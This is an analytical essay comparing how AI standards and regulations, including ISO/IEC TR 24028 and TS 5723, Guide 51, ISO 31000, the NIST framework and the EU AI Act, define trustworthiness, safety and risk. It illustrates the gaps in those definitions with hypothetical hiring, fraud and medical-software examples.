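A note under the definition in TR 24028 lists 12 characteristics of trustworthiness: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. The corresponding note in TS 5723 keeps all of these and adds accuracy, controllability and robustness. Both documents introduce the list with "for instance", so other characteristics can count too.

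According to another note, the characteristics that apply depend on the context, sector, product and technology. This is sensible, since privacy matters much more for medical records than for a weather forecast. But the notes don't specify who chooses the characteristics, so a supplier could pick those on which its product does well.

Neither list includes fairness, although TR 24028 says elsewhere that the trustworthiness of machine-learning systems implies fairness, meaning the absence of inappropriate bias. An assessor who worked only from the note could still pass the hiring tool without checking for discrimination.

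Researchers emphasise some characteristics of trustworthiness far more than others, and safety can get little attention. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviewed papers from two conferences on AI ethics and society and counted how many mentioned each characteristic it took from ISO. Transparency appeared in 21 of 43 papers, accountability in 12, robustness in four and safety in three. One of the conferences has "accountability" and "transparency" in its name, so the count may not represent AI research in general.

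The standards' definition has one clear advantage over a bare list because it gives a reason for including each characteristic, which is that stakeholders expect it. Smart and colleagues repeat the common objection that lists don't explain what their items have to do with trustworthiness. The definition also explains why trustworthiness is broader than reliability. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes correct functioning over time as what the two share, with trustworthiness adding characteristics such as privacy and accountability.

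### Trust and trustworthiness

TR 24028 defines trust as a user's or other stakeholder's degree of confidence that a product or system "will behave as intended". Trust in this sense is an attitude, which a survey can measure. Trustworthiness is an attribute of the system, so establishing it requires evidence about the system.

Trust does not always match trustworthiness. Smart and colleagues note that someone can be trustworthy even if nobody believes it, and that people often trust someone who then lets them down. People also misjudge machines. According to TR 24028, they stop using systems they find unreliable and can come to rely too much on highly reliable ones, such as those in aviation. This overreliance can cause failures in situations that the automation was not built to handle. A company that makes users more confident without improving the system may therefore make accidents more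 likely.

The definition of trust also concerns whether a system behaves as intended, presumably by its makers, while the definition of trustworthiness concerns what stakeholders expect. Under the definition of trust, a protester who fears a facial recognition camera because she is sure it works has a high degree of trust in it, though she might not say she trusts it.

### A fraud tool with satisfied customers

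Suppose a company sells software that writes personal messages to trick pensioners into sending money. Its customers expect at least 3% of the targets to pay, and the logs show that 4% do. On the lax reading, this software is trustworthy, because it is able to meet its customers' expectations and the logs are objective evidence of that.

The best defence of the definition is that it counts anyone affected by a system as a stakeholder. The pensioners are affected by the fraud tool, and they generally expect not to be robbed, even if they have never heard of the software. The tool therefore fails on the strict reading, which requires a system to meet every stakeholder's expectations. But a bank's fraud detector also fails on that reading, because it affects fraudsters, and some of them expect their payments to go through. To pass the detector and fail the fraud tool, an assessor has to decide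 that the pensioners' expectations are legitimate and the fraudsters' are not. The definition contains no word such as "legitimate" or "reasonable", so the assessor has to base this judgement on law or ethics.

Smart and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist trusts a driverless car to drive into a crowd. If the car obeys, it seems trustworthy to the terrorist but not to the pedestrians. They try to avoid making trustworthiness depend on who is judging by giving an "expectation-oriented" account, which defines it as a disposition to minimise errors in the expectations people form when they place their trust. One can do so by fulfilling an expectation or by telling people openly that one won't.

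This account works well for the two fraud systems. The fraud tool is untrustworthy because it depends on giving pensioners false expectations, while the bank's detector gives fraudsters no false expectations. However, the account allows a trustworthy system to do harm openly. Smart and colleagues argue that a military drone can be trustworthy without qualification, even though it attacks the other side, because it never gave that side any reason to expect help. Their argument is consistent, but anyone who takes "trustworthy" to mean "will not hurt me" would be badly misled.

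### Operators and subjects who want opposite things

Smart and colleagues mainly discuss national identification systems, which have to serve a whole population. Suppose such a system is expected both to keep citizens' data private and to do whatever a certain official asks. If the official asks for a citizen's records, the system will fail to meet somebody's expectations whatever it does. Better engineering can't help, because the expectations contradict each other. On the strict reading the system can't be trustworthy, and on the lax reading it is trustworthy whichever way it responds.

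TR 24028 reasonably answers this by asking writers to specify who trusts whom and in what respect. The system could then be trustworthy to the official as a source of records and untrustworthy to the citizen as a keeper of secrets. Shared terms are also meant to help stakeholders understand their differences and look for a resolution. But the qualification is easily lost. If the supplier's brochure just says "trustworthy", citizens won't know that it means trustworthy to the official.

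Smart and colleagues suggest that designers prevent the conflict by not making incompatible commitments. Designers could attach conditions to the promise of privacy, so that it doesn't cover someone known to have carried out a terrorist attack. They could also tell people in advance which expectations the system won't meet.

Warning people about a system works best when they can use a different one. A citizen who learns that officials can read her records may still need the identity card to see a doctor. Choosing whether to put privacy or access first is also a political decision. An assessor can check whether the system follows that decision, but the definition of trustworthiness doesn't help anyone make it.

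### Making a system trustworthy by lowering expectations

Suppose a symptom-checking app recognises 80% of emergencies, but its users expect it to recognise 95%. The developer can either improve the app or lower users' expectations by publishing a warning that it misses one emergency in five. Once all the users have read and believed the warning, the app meets their expectations, even though it recognises no more emergencies than before.

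A clause in TR 24028 describes managing expectations as "necessary to avoid breakdown of trust" when people expect too much. It calls for clarity about what the system can realistically do, including the range of inputs for which its outputs are reliable and how certain those outputs are. The next clause suggests labels stating the system's risks and limitations and the date of its last performance assessment.

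There is a good case for this. Smart and colleagues compare trustworthiness to being good at making promises, which includes refusing to make promises one can't keep. If a man asks his wife to fly a plane and she tells him she doesn't know how, her honesty is a sign of trustworthiness. They also cite the Confucian idea of *xin*, according to which a trustworthy person tries to make sure others see them as they really are. A user who knows the app misses one emergency in five can call a doctor instead, so an accurate warning may save lives.

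The defence depends on people being able to act on what they learn, so it is much weaker if the app is the only way to get an appointment. It also works only for expectations that are predictions. If patients are entitled to a service that recognises 95% of emergencies, a warning label doesn't remove the entitlement. And after years of bad service, people may give up and expect very little, without anyone telling them anything. A poor system would then count as trustworthy more easily than it would among people used to better service.

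### Properties that nobody can measure yet

TS 5723 adds a note that verifiability includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. Some important properties of AI systems are hard to measure, such as whether a model would resist every attempt to misuse it. A system might have such a property even if no one can show that it does.

On a natural reading of the definition, this system is not trustworthy in that respect, however good it may be. This is the definition's strongest point, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is trustworthy. A supplier can't make that claim just because nobody has found anything wrong with the system. The rule works only if an assessor treats the missing measurement as a gap in the case for the system. If the assessor instead drops the property from the list because it can't be measured, the lack of evidence makes the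 system easier to approve.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) turns the TS 5723 definition into a method of evaluation. It uses eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. An evaluator runs existing tests for each dimension, then converts the results to a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). Some bad results override the rest. For example, an agent that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more gets a 0 for safety.

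If no suitable test exists for a type of system, Raza and colleagues mark the dimension "N/A" instead of scoring it zero. They reason, correctly, that a missing measurement isn't a failure. A zero would be a made-up result, but "N/A" doesn't mean the system passed. Suppose a system scores 3 on seven dimensions and has no score for fairness. Its average is 3 if the evaluator leaves fairness out and about 2.6 if the evaluator counts it as zero. A buyer can't learn from either average whether the system is fair.

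Raza and colleagues avoid much of this problem by reporting each dimension separately, with no default average. The full profile shows the "N/A" that a one-word verdict would hide. They also exclude robots and real-time control from the framework because the tests aren't mature enough. Where measurements are missing, TR 24028 instead recommends managing the risk and treating an acceptable level of it as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

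### Lawful, ethical and robust

Other accounts of trustworthiness would change what an assessor looks at. For the hiring tool, the main differences would be:

| Account | What the assessor would check |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC definition | Whether evidence confirms the requirements that somebody derived from stakeholders' expectations |
| EU expert group | Whether the tool obeys the law, including discrimination law, respects ethical principles and works robustly |
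| Ability, benevolence and integrity | Whether applicants see the tool and the employer as competent, concerned for their interests and principled |
| Reliable machines, trustworthy people | How consistently the tool works and, separately, whether the employer and the supplier deserve trust |

In *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an expert group set up by the European Commission calls for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, with robustness covering both the technology and its social environment. The group makes this more specific with seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

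This approach excludes the fraud tool, which is illegal no matter how many customers like it. A supplier also gains little by lowering expectations, because warning customers that a system discriminates doesn't make the discrimination lawful. When stakeholders disagree, the law sometimes settles whose interest comes first.

The group's requirements are hard to verify, partly because the law differs between countries and people disagree about ethics. In July 2020, after a trial that ran until December 2019, the group published a checklist for applying the requirements. But the checklist is a self-assessment, which developers and the organisations that use AI complete for their own systems.

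Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, describe a wider gap between functional work, which aims to make systems reliable and safe, and normative work, which covers the rules those systems should follow. They say developers had trouble relating the EU's data protection law to technical choices, and they expect the AI Act to cause similar problems. They argue that even the glossary in the expert group's checklist leaves room for interpretation.

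Di Scala and colleagues propose a shared language for describing what each component of a system does and which principles it helps or harms. For instance, a component that recommends products may support robustness by giving consistent results but worsen bias by favouring items that are already popular. These descriptions would help a developer see which parts of the hiring tool to examine for discrimination, but they wouldn't settle how much discrimination is too much. Di Scala and colleagues also say that the language, which is still an initial design, should not serve as a stamp of approval.

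### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Organisational psychologists often use a model that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. In it, people judge whether someone is trustworthy by that person's ability (skill at the task), benevolence (concern for the interests of whoever trusts them) and integrity (consistently following acceptable values).

TR 24028 cites later research on the same three factors and applies them to AI. Ability becomes the capability to do a task, such as finding a tumour in a scan, and benevolence becomes the extent to which people believe that the system does good or avoids harm. Integrity is first described as respect for moral principles, but the attributes listed for it include completeness, accuracy and consistency, which need not involve morality. Of the three factors, the definition of trustworthiness mentions only ability, and the list of characteristics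 in its note doesn't include benevolence.

Singh and Mayer, one of whom helped to create the 1995 model, restore the other two factors by assessing the AI together with the organisation that uses it. They ask, for example, whether a bank's mortgage system explains its decisions in a way that helps applicants or misleads them. Their questions also show why the factors need separate answers. If the system favours married applicants, a married couple who oppose discrimination against single people may see it as benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity. Asking the couple only whether the system had met their expectations might not reveal this difference.

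The main problem is that Singh and Mayer define trustworthiness as the trusting person's own evaluation. The fraud tool may seem competent, kind and honest to the pensioners before they lose their money. An assessor would need objective evidence as well as opinions, and the word "verifiable" adds that requirement to the standards' definition. The two approaches can be combined. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several definitions based on ability, benevolence and integrity, including one that adds verifiability.

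### Machines that are reliable but not trustworthy

Many philosophers distinguish trusting something from merely relying on it. If a shelf collapses under your books, you may be annoyed, but it hasn't betrayed you. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) says this moral side of trust makes it fragile and makes violating it morally significant. For the philosopher Annette Baier, trustworthiness involves goodwill, and for Katherine Hawley it means living up to one's commitments. If a machine has no goodwill and can't make commitments, then on either account it can be reliable but not trustworthy.

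A standard can fairly define "trustworthiness" as a technical term, one that applies even to data. But a certificate with the word "trustworthy" on it will reach people who don't know the technical meaning and may think of honesty or goodwill. "Reliable" would be less likely to mislead them.

*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. On this view, an assessor of the hiring tool would report separate findings on the software and the employer, so that a good result for the software couldn't hide a bad one for the employer.

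Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that machines can be trustworthy if they meet obligations that come from their function. They argue that this explains why safety, justice and explainability appear on so many lists. But as Choi summarises the account in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, a system is obliged to do whatever task its designers made it for. The fraud tool was designed for fraud, so it seems to be trustworthy at that task. We therefore still have to judge whether a system's purpose is acceptable, even if we define trustworthiness by functions instead of expectations.

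Hawley's idea of commitments may be more useful to an assessor. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats trustworthiness as the capability to uphold predefined commitments, which developers record in documents called contracts. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes how to track the degree of trustworthiness over time. The supplier of the hiring tool could, for example, commit to a maximum difference between its error rates for men and women, and an assessor could check this every few months. Written commitments are much easier to verify than unspoken expectations. But a supplier who writes its own contract can fulfill it by promising very little, so applicants would need some say in what it contains.

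## Safety and risk: competing definitions in use at once

AI standards use the words "safety" and "risk" in several senses, which come from different fields. An engineer who designs machinery usually uses "risk" to mean the chance that somebody gets hurt, and how badly. A manager usually means anything uncertain that could affect the organisation's goals. In finance, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), risk can mean uncertainty about an investment's returns. Each sense works well enough in its own field, but the reader of an AI standard has to find out which one applies.

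The engineers' sense of risk appears in ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which is guidance for committees on how to address safety in the standards they write. The managers' sense appears in ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management. The EU AI Act defines risk as Guide 51 does but covers different kinds of harm.

| Document | Safety | Risk | What can suffer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
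| Guide 51 | "Freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Health, property, the environment |
| ISO 31000 | No definition | "Effect of uncertainty on objectives" | No definition |
| TR 24028 | Same words as Guide 51 | Same words as ISO 31000 | Same as Guide 51 |
| TS 5723 | A property of a system that endangers nobody and nothing under defined conditions | Plays no part in the definition of safety | Life, health, property, the environment |
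| EU AI Act | No general definition | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Health, safety, fundamental rights |

### Tolerable risk or no danger at all

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still injure people if it does so rarely or mildly enough. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether people can then avoid or limit the harm.

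TS 5723 has no such threshold. ISO/IEC define safety there as a property of a system: under defined conditions, the system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. In symbols, the two definitions are:

- **Guide 51:** for every hazard *h*, the probability *p*(*h*) and severity *s*(*h*) together fall within the set *T* of tolerable risks.
- **TS 5723:** for every condition *c* in the defined set *D*, the system never enters a state in the set *E* of dangerous states.

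Suppose a hospital's drug-dosing software prescribes a dangerous dose once in ten million prescriptions. The software is safe under Guide 51 if society tolerates that rate, which it may well do, since doctors make mistakes too. It is unsafe under TS 5723 if the error happens under the defined conditions.

A lenient assessor who replied that a chance of one in ten million doesn't "endanger" anybody would have to decide how much danger counts, which brings back the question of tolerable risk. The supplier could also define the conditions narrowly, for example by excluding patients who take other medicines. TS 5723 doesn't specify who defines the conditions, so its definition of safety has the same weakness as its definition of robustness.

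### From "expectation" to "property"

TS 5723 adapts its definition from ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard on software life cycles that defines safety as an "expectation" that a system will not endanger anyone. Suppose the dosing error comes from a rare combination of drugs, and nobody discovers this for three years. Under the older wording, the software was arguably safe until somebody found the fault, because everybody expected it to be harmless. Under the new wording, it was unsafe all along. The new wording is better because software can harm a patient even when everybody expects it to be safe.

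An assessor also usually can't show that a system meets the new definition, because nobody can observe the property directly, and tests, analysis and experience can only support an expectation. If the software makes one dangerous error in ten million prescriptions, a trial of one million representative prescriptions has about a 90% chance of finding none. An assessor who then certifies the software as safe in the TS 5723 sense is wrong, despite having good grounds for the certification.

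Guide 51 is closer to the older wording on this point. It explains "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, so the drug combination wouldn't count until somebody recognised it.

### The mixed definition in TR 24028

TR 24028 copies the definition of safety from Guide 51 word for word, and its source note records no change, but the meaning is different because it uses a different definition of risk. In ISO and IEC documents, a number after a word in a definition points to that word's own entry. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted, the number after "risk" points to an entry copied from ISO 31000 rather than from Guide 51.

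Substituting each document's definition of risk into its definition of safety gives:

- **Guide 51:** safety is freedom from any combination of the probability and severity of harm that is not tolerable.
- **TR 24028:** safety is freedom from any effect of uncertainty on objectives that is not tolerable.

The second version doesn't mention harm or specify whose objectives count. If the manufacturer's objectives are used, a robot that injures passers-by is safe as long as the injuries don't affect anything the manufacturer wants. A possible delay in delivery that the manufacturer can't tolerate would also make a robot unsafe, even if it never hurts anyone.

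The definitions also conflict over harm that is expected. A note in TR 24028, also from ISO 31000, defines an effect as "a deviation from the expected". Suppose a factory's managers know that one of its machines will crush exactly one worker's hand each year. This is a very large risk under Guide 51, because serious harm is certain, but arguably not a risk under the ISO 31000 definition, because nothing deviates from what the managers expect. They may not know which worker will be injured, but that uncertainty needn't affect the factory's objectives.

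A decent factory aims to injure nobody, and TR 24028 suggests safety as one of an organisation's main objectives, along with reputation, security, privacy and fairness. But counting safety among the objectives makes the definition circular, because safety then means freedom from intolerable effects on, among other things, safety.

The mix-up is probably an accident of copying two definitions from different sources. The wording in the first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defined safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", might have exposed it. Replacing "risk" there with the ISO 31000 definition produces "effect of uncertainty on objectives of harm", which is nonsense that a drafter would probably have noticed.

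Most readers of TR 24028 will understand "safety" in the ordinary way, and nobody has to conform to the report. The mixed definition could cause harm if a contract adopts the report's vocabulary, because the supplier's lawyers could argue that the parties agreed to protect the supplier's objectives and not the customers' health.

### Who decides what is tolerable

TR 24028 doesn't define "tolerable". Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society", and treats "acceptable" as a synonym. It lists several ways to determine the level: society's values, a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as cost-effectiveness. These can conflict, and Guide 51 doesn't rank them. For example, parents might want a toymaker to test every toy, while the toymaker finds it more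 cost-effective to test one in a thousand.

Guide 51 also calls for a review of the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. An error rate that was tolerable for an AI system two years ago may therefore be intolerable now if a better model costs no more.

The acceptable risk to each person can also depend on how many people are exposed. Billarand (2022) gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which sets its limits for cancer-causing chemicals this way. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to one in 100,000 of those exposed. It would cause about 0.01 cases among 1,000 factory workers, but 1,000 cases among 100 million consumers. Software raises the same issue, because a supplier can quickly sell the same system, with the same errors, to thousands of customers.

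Under Guide 51, the committee writing a standard decides who assesses the risk. For a known hazard, the committee can assess it. A standard for electrical sockets might fix the size of the holes so that a child's finger can't get in, and the manufacturer then only has to follow the dimensions. In other cases, the manufacturer identifies the hazards of its own product and decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

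Committees that write AI standards mostly leave others to decide which risks are acceptable. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 relies on context, contracts or the law to define an unacceptable risk. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that the harmonised standards on accuracy will mainly support procedures, leaving the main value judgements to providers and, in the end, to the authorities that enforce the law. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms or how to check that a system stays within it. In practice, the company selling the system therefore often decides what level of risk "the current values of society" allow, at least until a regulator or a court disagrees.

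No single threshold could suit all AI systems, so there is good reason to leave the number open. An error rate of 2% may be fine for film recommendations but would be terrible for a train's brakes. The company also knows its system best. But it makes money by selling the system, so it may tolerate more risk than the people who would be harmed.

Guide 51 gives more definite rules for reducing risk than for deciding how much risk to accept. Designers should first remove the hazard or make the design itself safer, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. Information must not replace the other measures. The developer of the symptom-checking app, for example, would have to do what it reasonably could to make the app miss fewer emergencies before relying on a warning.

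Guide 51 also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier didn't intend but could easily have predicted. TR 24028 copies Guide 51's definition of "intended use" but not its definition of misuse. This omission matters for chatbots because people will ask a general chatbot about their medicines even if its terms of use forbid it. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse.

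Guide 51 advises against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds no useful information, because people are likely to read it as a promise of no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". By the same reasoning, a certificate for an AI system should name the hazards the system protects against rather than call the system safe.

### Two hundred rejected applicants

Suppose 10,000 qualified people, half of them women, apply for 500 jobs at an employer. The employer's hiring system wrongly rejects 200 of the applicants, or 2%.

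Under the organisational definition, the result depends on the employer's objectives. If the employer only wants to fill 500 posts with qualified people, it still has 9,800 to choose from and loses almost nothing. If it measured the 2% in advance, the rejections don't deviate from what it expected. Its main risk is that some of the 200 sue. Suppose a lawsuit would cost €500,000 and the employer sees a 10% chance of one, so its expected loss is €50,000. If fixing the system would cost €80,000, an employer that looked only at money would leave it alone.

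The employer could instead make fair treatment of applicants an objective, and let the system wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified people. The 200 rejections would then be twice the limit, and the employer would have a reason to fix the system. ISO 31000 allows either choice, so the applicants' loss counts directly only if the employer decides that it should, even though they can lose the same jobs in both cases.

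TR 24028's definition of harm probably excludes all 200. A job that someone hasn't been offered isn't her property, so losing the chance of it isn't damage to property. Long unemployment can damage a person's health, but an assessor would have to trace the illness to this one rejection. Guide 51 defines harm the same way, so the hiring system may count as safe under that guide too.

Other passages in TR 24028 use a broader idea of harm. The report quotes a software quality standard, ISO/IEC 25010, in which "freedom from risk" includes risk to people's economic status. Another passage, on precaution in safety engineering, mentions harm to people's rights and freedoms. Either could cover the rejected applicants, so the result depends on which passage the assessor uses.

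The EU AI Act covers harm to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, so an assessor under the Act has to consider who is affected by a system's errors. Suppose a system makes 200 errors among 5,000 women and 5,000 men. If the errors affect 100 women and 100 men, the error rate is 2% for both. If they affect 150 women and 50 men, it is 3% for women and 1% for men, which is evidence of discrimination. An assessor who looked only at the overall error rate would miss this, because it is 2% in both cases.

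The first case is less clear, because EU law doesn't give anyone a right to a particular job. An evenly spread error may therefore not violate a fundamental right, even though 200 people lose a fair chance. The Act separately requires high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and this may protect those people better.

The Act's formula for risk is also hard to apply here. The probability of a wrongful rejection is 2%, but the severity of discrimination has no natural unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that health and safety seem easier to quantify than fundamental rights, which involve abstract legal ideas such as human dignity. An assessor who rates the severity of discrimination as 4 out of 5 is making a judgement rather than a measurement.

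### How risk management uses these terms

Risk management under ISO 31000 starts with an organisation's objectives. The organisation identifies its stakeholders and what they value, assesses what could go wrong, and decides what to do about each risk based on those objectives and its tolerance for risk. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on applying this approach to AI.

TR 24028 describes how to turn an objective into practical steps. In the hiring example, the employer's objective might be fairness. One threat to it is bias in the past hiring records that developers used to train the system. A possible control is to correct the training data, and an accompanying measure could be to compare the error rates for women and men every three months. The employer then keeps testing and improving the whole process.

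This is a sensible way to organise the work, and it makes people write down problems they might otherwise overlook. But it can't determine how large a difference in error rates the employer should accept, or which legal category the system belongs to. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches ISO/IEC 23894 and other standards to the Act's risk-management duties, but stresses that none of them determines whether a system is high-risk in law.

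*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) tries to connect the organisational and harm-based definitions in a machine-readable vocabulary. It keeps the uncertainty from ISO's definition but counts only risks that could cause harm. It also separates a consequence, the direct outcome for somebody's objectives, from an impact, the effect on individuals, groups or society. In the hiring example, the consequence is that the employer interviews fewer qualified people, and the impact is that 200 people lose their chance of a job. Recording both would stop the employer from treating a small consequence as proof of a small impact.

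### The NIST framework

The US standards agency NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) for organisations that design, develop or use AI. The framework is voluntary (OECD, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

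- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The NIST framework takes its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723, and its definition of validation from ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management. Its definitions of safety and robustness therefore have the same gaps as those in TS 5723.

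Although NIST cites ISO 31000 as its source, it defines risk as a measure that combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. This definition is much closer to the one in Guide 51, though like ISO 31000 it allows the consequences to be positive.

NIST also uses a broader idea of harm, with examples that include harm to a person's civil liberties, rights and economic opportunity, discrimination against groups, and harm to organisations and the environment. All 200 rejected applicants count as harmed in this sense, whether or not the errors fall evenly on women and men. The hiring system could still meet NIST's definition of "safe", which covers only life, health, property and the environment, but it might fail on fairness or validity. It is better to separate these findings than to use one broad definition of safety, provided that the assessor reports all of them.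 TS 5723's list of characteristics includes neither fairness nor explainability.

In its framework, NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, subject to law and the norms of its industry, although it advises stopping development or use when the risk is unacceptable. Two employers could therefore both follow the framework carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same hiring system.

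NIST may soon replace version 1.0 of its framework. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. By August 2026, NIST was working on a revised version but had not replaced the original. The instruction clearly affects the recommendation that organisations prioritise diversity and inclusion in their workforce. It doesn't mention the fairness characteristic, and whether a hiring system is fair is a separate question from whether its developers are diverse, but NIST could change that part as well. A company that claims to follow "the NIST framework" should therefore name the version.

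### Why the EU wanted its own standards

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), compares international AI standards with what the Act needs. The JRC's main objection is to how the standards define risk. They tend to address risks to the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act addresses risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The JRC calls the differences between these two kinds of risk management "fundamental".

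Under ISO 31000, a company is free to make individuals' rights one of its objectives, but a law can't depend on companies doing so voluntarily. The employer that wants only to fill 500 posts could follow the standard carefully and never examine what happens to the 200 applicants.

The JRC gives several other reasons:

- International standards often focus on the organisation, whereas the Act needs standards that deal with the risks of each product throughout its life.
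- Some documents contain only guidance, so they can't support the legal presumption that whoever follows a harmonised standard meets the law.
- Requirements that are too abstract or open are also of little use, because a provider can't tell how to meet them.
- Existing standards did not cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. This was in 2024, and the technology has moved a long way since.

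The JRC thinks that parts of ISO/IEC 42001 are usable and that international work on transparency could provide a solid foundation, especially if it covers everything the Act requires. The JRC's earlier *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (2023), by Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, found that European committees already planned to fill many of the gaps.

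The European committee JTC 21 reached a similar view on its standards for risk management and trustworthiness. It declined to develop them jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). For risk management, the JRC suggests learning from European product safety standards, which already address harm from products. Those standards give little help with fundamental rights, so the drafters have to work that part out themselves.

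A better definition of risk still doesn't settle how much risk is tolerable. The JRC wants providers to show through tests, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their measures against risk work. It accepts that a standard may not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and asks instead for clear criteria for choosing them. This would be an improvement for the rejected applicants, because the provider would have to examine the harm to them and justify its threshold, though they might still find that threshold unacceptable.

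### Whether acceptable risk makes a system trustworthy

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU AI Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, not the final law, and focused on AI in public services.

The Commission aims to get people to use AI by making it trustworthy. To do this, its proposal requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. The assessment depends on whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and the proposal bans uses whose risks are unacceptable. A system therefore counts as trustworthy once somebody has judged its risks acceptable.

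Laux and colleagues first object that the proposal would leave it mostly to developers, who often assess their own systems, to judge whether a risk is acceptable. That judgement depends partly on values, and technical expertise doesn't give developers any special authority on those. The proposal also doesn't define a role for the people who are subject to an AI system's decisions.

They also argue that a single judgement before a system goes on sale can't establish trustworthiness, because an organisation becomes and stays trustworthy through continuing checks, communication and accountability. The organisation that uses the system has to be trustworthy too. A good hiring system can still do harm if the employer ignores every complaint about it.

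Third, Laux and colleagues consider whether people would trust the approved systems. They screened 541 papers on trust and AI in the public sector and closely reviewed nine empirical ones. In a Japanese study, people trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting waste, although the proposed Act classed neither service as high-risk. Other work found that people trust a system more when told that a human takes part in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that this might happen even if the human has almost no influence on the result. None of the empirical studies in their sample had participants from the EU, so this evidence can't show how Europeans will react to the Act.

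Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, reject the charge of confusion. Writing about digital health, they read the Act as using acceptable risk only "as a means to better align AI systems and regulation". A patient can't investigate every system a hospital uses, so she has to rely on signs of trustworthiness, which Ho and Caals call proxies. These include the CE marking, which indicates that a product conforms to EU law, as well as risk management, technical documents and human oversight. The Act requires stronger proxies where the risk is greater, and regulators are supposed to check that the proxies are reliable.

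Ho and Caals are right that using one thing as a test for another doesn't make the two identical, just as a school can use an exam to judge what pupils know without equating marks with knowledge. But the exam is useful only if pupils who know more tend to score higher, and Ho and Caals don't show that systems with acceptable risks tend to be trustworthy. They themselves accept that the usual proxies may be inadequate when companies test new systems in real conditions or in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for experiments.

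Their reply also leaves largely open the question of who judges. The final Act still requires residual risk to be acceptable. It also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the impact on fundamental rights. This adds a second judgement to the provider's, but the affected people make neither. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports continuing criticism that the Act neglects the ethical and personal side of trust, especially in healthcare, where patients depend on their relationships with doctors and regulators.

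For the hiring system, the approach Laux and colleagues prefer would mean measuring errors regularly, telling applicants about them and letting rejected applicants challenge the decision. These steps could catch mistakes that an assessment before sale had missed, but they might not make people more trusting. Laux and colleagues cite a British requirement for annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments. The requirement was meant to build trust through openness, but it seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies.

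## What is assessed: an organisation, a process or an AI system

An employer who wants assurance about a hiring system can ask an assessor to examine the company that sells it, how it was built, or the system's decisions. Each examination uses different evidence and supports a different conclusion.

| Object of assessment | Evidence | What a favourable statement asserts |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's management system | Policies, assigned duties, risk assessments, internal audits, interviews with staff | The organisation runs its AI work as the standard requires |
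| The development process | Data records, design decisions, test plans and change logs for one system | The developers followed the specified steps |
| The system's behaviour | Test results, logs of outputs and actions, measurements during use | The system reached a certain level under the tested conditions |

Suppose the seller's policy is to check every hiring model for bias before release. An assessor of the management system confirms that the policy exists, that a named manager is responsible for it and that staff followed it in a sample of cases. An assessor of the development process finds out whether the developers of this model ran the check, what data they used and how they dealt with the result. Only an assessor of the system itself runs job applications through the model and counts its errors for women and for men.

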